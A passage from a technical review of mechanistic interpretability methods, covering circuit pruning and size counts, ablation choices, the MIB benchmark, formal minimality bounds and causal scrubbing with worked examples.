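A network could handle an unfamiliar encoding by translating it into a convenient one and then running a standard algorithm. If so, networks trained on different encodings would differ only in their first few layers.

*Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) tests this idea on the Collatz procedure, which halves even numbers and multiplies odd numbers by 3, then adds 1 to the odd numbers' result. The networks learn to predict the result of a long run of these steps. The length of the run depends on the last binary digits of the starting number, and accuracy depends heavily on the base used to write that number. In base 24, the last digit determines the last three binary digits, because 24 is a multiple of 8. In an odd base such as 3, even telling whether a number is odd requires every digit.

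This suggested that networks first convert the input to binary, and that odd bases do worse because they are harder to convert. The paper tests this with networks trained only on base conversion, using 14 input bases, four output bases and two networks for each of the 56 pairs. Each network was trained on 700 million examples. Some conversions worked, but all the other networks scored below 0.2%. A network that reads an odd base is therefore unlikely to start by converting the number to binary, since networks trained only on that conversion could not learn it.

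This is evidence against a universal "translate, then compute" strategy, though it doesn't rule out translation on easier tasks. The convergence that Scullen and colleagues found for increasing subsequences might be an example.

### Is there a difference to rank?

On some tasks, networks trained on different encodings learn different algorithms, which gives a ranking something to separate. The most direct evidence is the encoding-specific algorithms in Scullen and colleagues' permutation networks, because those networks were trained separately and compared using both probes and ablations. The accuracy and learning-order results are much weaker evidence about algorithms. For the longest increasing subsequence, by contrast, a ranking might have little to separate beyond the steps that read the input.

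None of these experiments measured how large an explanation each network needs, and a literature search found no other study that did so across encodings. The closest is *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026), which compares independently trained transformers. Their weights had a cosine similarity near zero, but in each network's 64-dimensional internal state, the paper isolates a three-dimensional subspace that is enough to preserve accuracy. Removing that subspace reduces accuracy to chance. A similar measurement across encodings would be valuable, but it would give only the size of the subspace, and an explanation also has to describe what the network computes there.

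For modular addition, some of the answer follows from geometry. A one-hot network can use its embedding table to place its numbers on a circle, and a circle-encoded network receives them that way, so the two could run the same algorithm after that. A binary network can't place its numbers on a circle with a linear embedding, which assigns each binary digit a fixed vector and adds up the vectors of the digits that are 1. Any two digits then produce four points that form a parallelogram, and a parallelogram fits on a circle only if it is a rectangle. The vectors for all the digits (six of them for addition modulo 59) would therefore have to be at right angles to one another, but in a plane at most two can be. To use the clock or pizza algorithm, a binary network must first build the circle in its non-linear layers, a step the other two networks don't need.

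## Counting the components of a circuit at a fixed level of performance

The simplest way to measure the size of an explanation is to count the parts of the network that it uses. Researchers remove as many parts as they can while the network still performs a task well enough, and the number left is the size of the circuit. By this measure, the network with the smaller circuit learned the more interpretable algorithm.

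### From a network to a number

To get a count, a researcher has to choose a unit. Large units include whole attention heads and MLP layers. Smaller ones include neurons (the individual units of an MLP layer), connections between parts, and single weights. The researcher also chooses a target loss, then *prunes* the network, ablating units until removing any more would push the loss above the target. If C is the set of units left, |C| is their number, and loss(C) is the network's loss with everything else ablated, then the size at target t is

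size(t) = the smallest |C| for which loss(C) ≤ t.

Without a performance target, the count is meaningless, because the smallest circuit is always the empty one. Zhong and colleagues trained a constant-attention network on addition modulo 59. If the circles in its embedding are counted as components, one is enough for 30% accuracy and three are enough for 90%. Which details belong to the circuit also depends on the target. In the modulo-113 network, the skip connection that Nanda and colleagues left out of their analysis can be omitted for a target loss of 10⁻⁶, but must be included for 5 × 10⁻⁷.

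To avoid relying on one target, a researcher can repeat the pruning at many targets and plot circuit size against loss. If one network's curve lies below another's everywhere, it has the smaller circuit at every target. The curves can also cross. A network that combines a simple, rough algorithm with many small corrections will have a small circuit at loose targets and a large one at strict targets, so a count at any single target can't rank it fairly.

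### Sparse and dense transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used this kind of count in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* to test whether networks with few connections learn simpler circuits. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept over the first half of training, and in their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

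They wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. In a third, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow the variable's name.

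In their circuits, a *node* is a single neuron, a single entry of an attention head's query, key or value vectors, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the vector that runs through the transformer. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one entry and writes one entry forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges. The main score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the tasks.

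The pruning works as follows.

1. Every node gets an adjustable number called a mask. If the mask is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activity stays fixed at its average over the training data, at every position in the text.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.
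3. A search then finds the number of nodes that just meets the target loss, which is 0.15 in most of the experiments. The method also rescales and shifts the pruned model's logits, a step that Gao and colleagues are not sure is justified in general.
4. Because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate, an automatic tuner repeats the pruning 256 times for each model and task.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right continuation, while guessing between two options would cost about 0.69.

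At any target loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with comparable loss on the training data. The result therefore doesn't depend on choosing a target of 0.15. Ablating only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

Part of the 16-fold gap may come from how the method counts edges. Suppose pruning leaves ten nodes that feed into ten others. In a dense network, all 100 weights between them count as edges, even if most hardly matter, because the method removes nodes, not individual weights. In a sparse network, training has already set most of those weights to zero. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be ideal. This would probably shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones, though it is hard to guess by how much.

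They also varied sparsity and model size, and plotted circuit size at the fixed task loss against the model's general loss on Python code. With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser models had smaller circuits but higher general loss, so sparsity trades capability for interpretability. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, and adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduced both general loss and circuit size. Longer training reduced general loss but usually made the circuits larger.

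The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable.

A small circuit is only useful if someone can understand it, so they also spent about a day of a researcher's time trying to understand each of three circuits. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

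The bracket circuit made it possible to predict one of the model's mistakes. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something real, and stronger evidence than a low edge count alone. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, so these examples don't show how readable a typical circuit of that size would be.

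The edge count also leaves out the work of finding the circuit within the network. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such edges. The simplified description of that circuit also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. A researcher who tried to trace the circuit without knowing the task would have to sort through all of these edges.

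### Comparing large units with small ones

An edge in this work is a single weight, but in many other studies it is a connection between two whole attention heads or layers. Nine edges of one kind are obviously not the same amount of circuit as nine of the other. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits in language models, propose a way to convert between levels of detail. They call it the weighted edge count:

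|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|.

The sum runs over every edge in the circuit from one part of the network, u, to another. N_u is the set of neurons in u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. A "neuron" here is any single entry of a part's output vector. Each edge counts in proportion to the share of u's neurons that the circuit includes.

For example, suppose a layer has 100 neurons and sends its output to 20 later parts of the network. A circuit that includes the whole layer and all its outgoing connections has a total of 20. If the circuit includes only five of the neurons, each connection counts for 0.05, and the total is 1. A circuit that keeps all 100 neurons but only one of the 20 connections also has a total of 1. The formula treats the last two circuits as equally large, but this is a convention. A person might find five neurons much easier to understand than a connection that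 carries the output of all 100.

The benchmark divides this count by the number of possible edges in the network, and calls the resulting fraction k. Its measure of faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the gap between the logits of two answers, the right one and the one that would be right for an altered version of the input. N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit with the same gap as the full network scores 1, and an empty circuit scores 0.

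Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes instead of one, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculate the area between the faithfulness curve and the line f = 1. This area is the *integrated circuit-model distance*, and lower is better. A second score, the area under the faithfulness curve, is higher for circuits that contain the parts that help performance. The distance is more suitable for explaining a whole algorithm, because it also penalises circuits that outperform the network.

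Whether a circuit is measured in nodes or edges has a large effect on the results. One test uses GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". Random circuits had a distance of 0.75. A fast method for estimating which edges matter scored 0.03, while the same method applied to nodes scored 0.38. Mueller and colleagues think that nodes do badly because including a node adds all of its outgoing edges to the circuit's size. If so, much of the difference comes from how size is counted rather than from how well each version of the method locates the algorithm.

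The benchmark compares methods on the same network, and its scores are less suitable for comparing networks, because one percent of a large network's edges can be far more edges than one percent of a small network's. The area also gives little weight to small circuits, which matter most for interpretability, because circuits with more than a tenth of the edges account for nine tenths of the range. If faithfulness jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5% of the edges in one network and at 2% in another, the second network needs four times the share of its edges, but the two distances differ by only 0.015. The curves themselves, or the raw edge counts at several faithfulness targets, would show the difference much more clearly.

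### Counts are upper bounds

Size(t) is the size of the smallest circuit that meets the target, but we usually can't be sure that a search has found that circuit. The 512 MLP units in the modulo-113 network alone have more than 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, too many to try. Any circuit that meets the target therefore gives an upper bound on size(t), and a better search might still find a smaller one.

Different search methods can therefore give different counts for the same network. Gao and colleagues compared their learned masks with a method that needs less compute, which ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. The learned masks produced much smaller circuits at every performance target. These circuits still often included nodes that did almost nothing, which the researchers removed by hand before interpreting the circuits.

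*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example of how badly a reasonable search can do. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units. It combines the units with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

- Unit 1 computes x₂.
- Units 2 and 3 both compute x₁.
- Units 4 and 5 both compute x₁ XOR x₂.
- Unit 6 computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

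The duplicates cancel, so the network's output is x₂. A greedy search, which removes one unit at a time as long as the output stays correct, can remove unit 6. It then stops, because removing any one of the remaining five units changes the output. The search returns a circuit of five units, although unit 1 alone is enough. Units 2 and 4 together also compute x₂, but neither does so alone, so a search that reached that pair would stop at two units.

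Hadad and colleagues distinguish several grades of minimality. The weakest, *quasi-minimal*, requires only that the circuit contain at least one unit whose removal breaks it. A circuit is *locally minimal* if removing any single unit breaks it, *subset-minimal* if removing any group of units breaks it, and *cardinally minimal* if no smaller faithful circuit exists in the network. Only a cardinally minimal circuit has a size equal to size(t).

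Greedy search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit if adding units to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network lacks this property, since unit 1 alone is a faithful circuit, but adding unit 2 makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds under certain conditions if a circuit must be faithful across a whole range of inputs and ablation values, rather than for a few samples.

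They can also put a lower bound on the size. A *blocking set* is a group of units such that every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. If {A} and {B, C} are blocking sets, for example, a faithful circuit must contain A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two units. In general, the lower bound is the size of the smallest collection that includes a member of every known blocking set. Finding that collection is the *minimum hitting set* problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but modern solvers often succeed in practice.

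On small image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three units. In some runs, the greedy circuit was as large as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit met the standard. In others, the true minimum lies between the lower bound and the size of the greedy circuit, which is an upper bound. These bounds would be useful for ranking networks, because if one network's upper bound is below another's lower bound, a better search can't reverse their order.

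The guarantees take a lot of computation. For classifiers of handwritten digits, ordinary search took about 0.3 seconds and found circuits with 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19.2% of them stayed faithful under every allowed small change to the input. Circuits proven to stay faithful had 15.8 neurons on average and took about ten minutes each. The other three image datasets showed the same pattern, with slightly larger circuits and much longer search times. Proofs over a continuous range of inputs matter less for modular addition, where a researcher can check all 3,481 inputs, but the range of possible ablation values is still continuous.

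### Many circuits for one behaviour

A network can also contain several circuits that perform the same task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that got every answer right with the rest of the network removed.

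For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. The number grew quickly with the size of the network. None of the networks they trained in their wider experiments had exactly one such interpretation.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Enumerating all its circuits was impossible, but the last few layers alone contained 3,209 that worked.

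These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to name *the* circuit behind a behaviour, but a smaller one for the count, because the smallest size is a single number even when several circuits tie for it. The count can't identify the algorithm, however. If one minimal circuit has several incompatible interpretations, they all have the same size, even though some may be much easier to understand than others. Méloux and colleagues also question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected for using one more node, and in their experiments sparsity did not single out one explanation.

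XOR is an unusually easy test to pass, because a circuit has only four cases to get right. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of interpretations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 cases and 59 possible answers, which should rule out many accidental circuits. But the network is also far larger, so it has many more candidate circuits, and no one can enumerate them to check which effect is larger.

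### The value that replaces a removed unit

The count depends on the value that replaces a removed unit, because that value affects the loss. With a target loss of 8 × 10⁻⁷, the skip connection in the modulo-113 network would belong to the circuit under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can damage the network's performance. The replacement deletes information that the network needed, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. For example, the new value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the rest of the network's activity in a way that never happened in training.

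To reduce spoofing, *optimal ablation* replaces the unit with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, found by gradient descent. This loss is never higher than that of any other replacement that ignores the input, including zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling ablation (which takes the value from another random input). If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and the best constant must do at least as well as that average.

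So for a given target loss, the smallest circuit under optimal ablation can't be larger than the smallest under any of these alternatives, and it may be much smaller. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, on the same kind of sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, the rise in loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the rise under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling.

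A smaller circuit isn't necessarily a more complete explanation. Suppose a neuron detects that the text is inside a string, and has the same value in every example of the string-closing task. Replacing it with its average over the task then changes nothing, so it is left out of the circuit even if the model couldn't do the task without it. Replacing it with an optimised constant can also remove it from the circuit. Gao and colleagues took their averages over the general training data, which makes such omissions less likely.

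They had a similar problem when they tried *activation patching*, which takes the replacement from a paired example. In the task about sets and strings, both examples in a pair use the same variable name, so the part of the circuit that copies the name has the same activity in both, and patching misses it. Good scores were much easier to get this way, but the circuits were unsatisfying. Their mean ablation is a fairly lenient test, since resampling was much harder for their circuits to pass in early experiments.

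The benchmark results also depend on the replacement values. When Mueller and colleagues ran one search method on GPT-2 small, the distance was 0.03 with values from altered inputs, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimised constants. But the final evaluation also used values from altered inputs, which favoured the search that had used them. On a network built to contain a known circuit, the search with altered inputs did worst. It scored 0.73 for picking out the correct edges, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for averages and 0.77 for optimised constants.

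Requiring a circuit to work over a range of ablation values avoids having to pick a single one. Hadad and colleagues did this for their digit classifiers. Of the circuits found with zero ablation, 58.0% stayed faithful over the full range, as did 55.7% of those found with mean ablation. The circuits with a proof of faithfulness over the range averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 and 19.2 for the two standard methods. On the other datasets, the sizes were nearly the same. At least in these small networks, the much stricter test hardly changed the number of neurons but did change which circuits passed.

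### How much one unit can do

Counting gives every unit the same weight, however complicated what it computes is. In the extreme case, a researcher could treat the whole network as one unit and report a circuit of size one. Using smaller units reduces this problem, but a single neuron can still carry a lot of information in how strongly it responds.

In the bracket circuit, for example, one node takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. To see how common this is, Gao and colleagues forced every node in their circuits to take only two values and measured how much the loss rose. The results were noisy, but among models with the same total number of parameters, the loss generally rose less in those with more nonzero weights. However, models with fewer nonzero weights had circuits with fewer edges. Making a model sparser can therefore leave fewer connections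 to explain but make each node's activity harder to summarise, and counting edges captures only the first effect.

An analyst can also lower a count by merging units. In the bracket circuit, two attention layers wrote almost the same signal to the same place, so Gao and colleagues removed the second layer and scaled up the first. They checked that replacing the second signal with a scaled copy of the first barely hurt performance, and warned that careless rescaling of this kind can hide real complexity.

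Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight, the smallest unit of a circuit, matters. They set each sampled weight to zero in turn and found where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then examined those places and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

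A good rule has to cover most of a weight's effect and leave little of it outside the rule. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0001, this recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule does *not* apply cuts the increase to 0.0008, 20% of the effect lies outside the rule. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test requires the average score on ten new samples of text to be reliably high.

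| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes the strictest test on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The first model comes from Gao and colleagues. The percentages cover only nonzero weights, and the paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one had about six times the other's share of interpretable weights, which suggests that having fewer parts isn't its only advantage.

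Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model failed the strictest test. Some of them may have a simple role that the rules couldn't express, because most rules used only one or two neighbouring words. Changing the language model that writes the rules also shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points on the less strict tests, although the order of the four models stayed the same. And a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes, so even a weight that passes is only partly explained.

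Looking at single weights can also show detail that is lost when the units are larger. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in the Python model that responds mostly to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and each got its own rule. Some applied to one-digit numbers, others to two-digit or three-digit numbers. This neuron would count as one unit, labeled "detects digits", in a circuit made of neurons, but as nine units with nine separate rules in a circuit made of weights.

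## Causal scrubbing and the share of performance an explanation recovers

A circuit is a list of parts, and its size doesn't show whether anyone knows what the parts compute. Someone could find the 12 nodes that close a string in Gao and colleagues' model without knowing what each one does. *Causal scrubbing* tests more detailed explanations, including ones that specify what each part represents. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The method finds all the internal activity that could vary without hurting performance if the explanation were right, replaces it with activity from other inputs, and measures how much the network's loss rises.

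### The explanation as a graph

To use the method, a researcher has to write the explanation in three parts.

- **The network's graph.** Its nodes are pieces of the network's computation, such as the output of an attention head, and its edges show which pieces feed into which. The researcher can redraw this graph freely as long as the output stays the same for every input.
- **The interpretation.** This is a second, usually smaller graph, whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
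- **The mapping.** It matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the network, and each edge to an edge. Network nodes with no match are irrelevant according to the explanation.

The mapping implies only that if two inputs give an interpretation node the same value, the matching network node's activity on one input should work just as well as its activity on the other. It doesn't specify how the network represents that value.

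The scrubbing then goes as follows.

1. Draw a reference input at random from the data and keep its label for scoring.
2. Start at the network's output and work backwards. At each node, look at the nodes that feed into it.
3. If a feeding node is in the interpretation, draw a new input at random from those that give the matching interpretation node the same value as the reference input does. The new input then serves as the reference for everything further back on that path.
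4. If a feeding node is not in the interpretation, use its activity on a completely random input. All such nodes that feed into the same place share one random input.
5. On reaching the inputs, run the network forwards with this mixture of activity and compute the loss against the label from step 1.
6. Repeat many times and average the losses.

Each path draws its own inputs, so the same attention head can have different activations for each later component that uses it. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, which makes the method slow for large explanations. Chan and colleagues prove in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* that this procedure randomises as much as possible while keeping each combination of incoming values at each interpretation node as frequent as it is in real data.

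### One example by hand

A longer write-up, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, illustrates the swaps with a network that receives three numbers. According to the explanation, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D computes whether at least one of these is true. Under this explanation, the third number and another node, C, are irrelevant. To get exact figures, suppose each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the right answer is "true" whenever the first or second number is greater than 3.

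Let the reference input be (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true".

- D needs an input for which at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. Say the draw is (8, 0, 4).
- A needs an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, so it must be greater than 3. Say the draw is (6, 1, 9).
- B needs an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the second number, so it must be 3 or less. Say the draw is (2, 3, 5).
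- C can use any input, such as (1, 7, 2).
- Only the first number should matter to A, so A keeps the 6 and takes its other two numbers from a random input. If that is (0, 9, 3), A receives (6, 9, 3). In the same way, B keeps the 3 and might receive (7, 3, 8).

If the explanation is right, A outputs "yes", B outputs "no", and D still outputs the right answer, "true", even though the scrubbed network never received (5, 6, 7).

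Suppose a researcher overlooks B and proposes that the answer depends only on whether the first number is greater than 3. Causal scrubbing then gives B a random input. In the 60% of cases where the first number is greater than 3, the network is still right. In the other 40%, the right answer depends on the second number, but the network uses the second number from another input, and the two give different answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The scrubbed network is wrong 19.2% of the time, while the original is never wrong.

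### Why swap activity instead of deleting it

Chan and colleagues prefer resampling ablation to zero and mean ablation because they think a part's activity should count as irrelevant if the network uses no information in it, even if the network needs that activity to stay within its usual range. Resampling keeps the activity in that range and removes only its connection to the current input.

They also give examples in which deletion misleads. Suppose a network predicts a quantity, and setting an irrelevant part of the network to its average value raises all the predictions. This ablation would improve performance on data where the predictions are usually too low, and would make the part look important on data where they are usually too high. In another example, a network relies on one module but has a backup that takes over when the module's output is zero. Zeroing the module then does little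 damage, so the module looks irrelevant. Replacing the module's activity with its activity on a random input does more damage, because the backup stays off and the network uses the wrong information.

Li and Janson would call this last effect spoofing and count it against resampling. The disagreement arises partly because the two methods suit different questions. Deletion is better for testing whether the network could do the task without the module. Resampling is better for testing whether the network normally uses the module, which we need to know to explain the network's algorithm.

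### Loss recovered and its baseline

To make the scrubbed loss easier to read, researchers convert it into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_network).

L_network is the original network's loss. To compute L_baseline, Chan and colleagues shuffle the network's outputs among the inputs, so that each output is scored against another input's label. The explanation "nothing matters" has the same loss when scrubbed, so it scores 0%, while "everything matters" scores 100%. Scores can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, and Chan and colleagues warn in the appendix that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

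The shuffled baseline performs worse than always giving the most common answer. In the three-number example, 84% of the right answers are "true", so shuffled outputs are wrong 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 26.9% of the time. Using the error rate as the loss, the explanation that overlooks B recovers 1 − 19.2/26.9, or 29%. But always answering "true" would be wrong only 16% of the time, which would count as 40% recovered.

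### Balanced brackets

The same thing happened in one of the method's first real tests. Chan and colleagues studied a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It classified 99.99% of random sequences correctly. Based on earlier work, they thought the model used two tests. The count test checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The horizon test goes through the sequence from right to left and checks that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones.

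In the first explanation, two heads carry the result of the count test to the output and a third carries the result of the horizon test. Later versions refine it in stages. The last column below uses a constant guess as the baseline instead of the shuffled one. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so always giving "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of −(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573.

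| Explanation | Scrubbed loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered | Recovered relative to a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matters | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads for the count test, one for the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| The same, but the first two heads also check that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Adds where those two heads get the count | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
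| Adds how the third head checks each position instead | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Adds both | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Nothing matters | 4.30 | 61% | 0% | −651% |

The most complete explanation recovers 72% of the loss, but the constant guess would recover 87% on the original scale. The explanation's scrubbed loss is 1.22, more than twice that of the constant guess.

The shuffled baseline is so high because the network is extremely confident. Shuffling makes it wrong about 38% of the time, so an average loss of 4.30 means that the loss on wrong answers averages about 11, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 1 in 70,000. Almost anything that avoids confident mistakes gets a high score against this baseline.

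The explanation still has some value, since the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. Much of the scrubbed network's loss comes from being as confident as the original even when it is wrong. Rescaling and shifting its logits, as Gao and colleagues did with their pruned models, would probably bring the loss below 0.573. The recovered percentage doesn't distinguish information lost by the explanation from the scrubbed network's overconfidence about what remains.

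Small differences on this scale can also be important. When Chan and colleagues specified that the first two heads get the count from a particular head in the first layer, the explanation recovered 88%. When they replaced that head's output with its output on a random input, the explanation still recovered 84%. Treating the head as irrelevant to the count test therefore lowered the score by only four percentage points.

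The score can also rise for the wrong reasons. The researchers' first account of how the third head checks each position recovered 77%. This test was very strict because the head checks for a failure anywhere in the sequence, and the scrubbing drew separate inputs for up to 40 positions. If even one input showed any sign of imbalance, the network would tend to answer "unbalanced". A better description of the first layer's attention raised the score to 84%. So did a different change that only added detail about where each position's information came from, although the researchers came to think this second improvement was unjustified.

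### Predicting repeated text

In the other main test, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the same group studied *induction heads* in a two-layer language model with attention heads but no MLP layers. Induction heads help predict repeated text. If "Dursley" appears in a text as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "urs" comes up again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

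In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. An induction head in the second layer then forms a *query* from the current token, compares it with a *key* at each earlier position, and copies the *value* at the best match. The researchers tested whether queries and values come only from the tokens themselves, and whether keys come only from that first-layer head.

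This experiment used a different baseline. Giving the induction heads activity from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each percentage is the share of that 0.053 increase that an explanation avoids. The claims about queries, values and keys recovered 51%, 90% and 79% when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together.

To improve on this, the researchers first allowed for the average attention that all first-layer heads pay to the current and previous tokens, which raised the score to 62%. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Leaving several first-layer heads unscrubbed raised it to 91%, but the explanation specified much less about those heads. The final version treated three of the heads as if they attended only to the current token when forming queries. It recovered 86%, but the researchers preferred it because it was more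 specific.

These scores aren't comparable with the ones for brackets. The naive explanation's 35% corresponds to a scrubbed loss of about 0.194. If the baseline loss had been 4.30, as it was for brackets, the same explanation would have scored 99%.

In the discussion below *Causal scrubbing*, one of the authors wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but he was unsure whether lower scores meant "mostly right" or "too incomplete to be useful". In a later review, he still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He thought the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

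### How a false explanation can pass

A very coarse explanation can get a perfect score without describing how the network works. For example, an interpretation could have a single node that computes a + b modulo 59, mapped onto an entire network that has learned this task. It only allows swaps between pairs with the same sum modulo 59, such as (40, 30) and (20, 50). These pairs have the same right answer, so swapping the network's outputs among them leaves the average loss unchanged. The interpretation would therefore score 100% on both a clock network and a pizza network, even though they use different algorithms.

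Causal scrubbing can still distinguish two algorithms with the same outputs if the interpretation has separate nodes for intermediate steps on which the algorithms differ. Suppose an interpretation of modular addition has one node for cos(w(a+b)) and another for sin(w(a+b)). In an ideal clock, these coordinates are the same for every pair with the same sum, so drawing them from different pairs doesn't change the result. In an ideal pizza, both coordinates also contain the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is 0.86 for (40, 30) and 0.03 for (20, 50). With k = 1, taking the cosine coordinate from the first pair and the sine coordinate from the second gives a point at about 4 degrees. The right answer, 11, is at 67 degrees, and the nearest number to the new point is 1. An explanation that describes a pizza as a clock would therefore lose performance under scrubbing if it had separate nodes for the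 two coordinates.

A more serious failure is *cancellation*, where swaps that improve performance on some inputs offset swaps that worsen it on others. Suppose a network adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is equally likely to be 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. Its average error is 2. Now consider the false explanation that the network ignores the last entry. To test it, scrubbing replaces that entry with a random one. Half the time the entry doesn't change, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0, and a quarter of the time a −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the network's performance.

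Looking at individual inputs would reveal the problem, because the error changes by 2 on half of them. This kind of cancellation can only happen in a network that makes mistakes, since swaps can't improve on a perfect one. It should therefore matter less for modular addition than for language models.

Chan and colleagues use the average because an explanation that had to match every output would also have to account for any noise in the network's behaviour, even noise that doesn't affect overall performance. They suggest a different safeguard, in which an adversary tries to make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the scrubbed loss most. An adversary could challenge the false explanation about the list of numbers by pointing out that the last entry matters.

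### Swaps that should change the answer

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Roughly, changing a variable in the simple model and making the matching change in the detailed one should produce corresponding results. The theory covers activation patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing, which it treats as a form of ablation.

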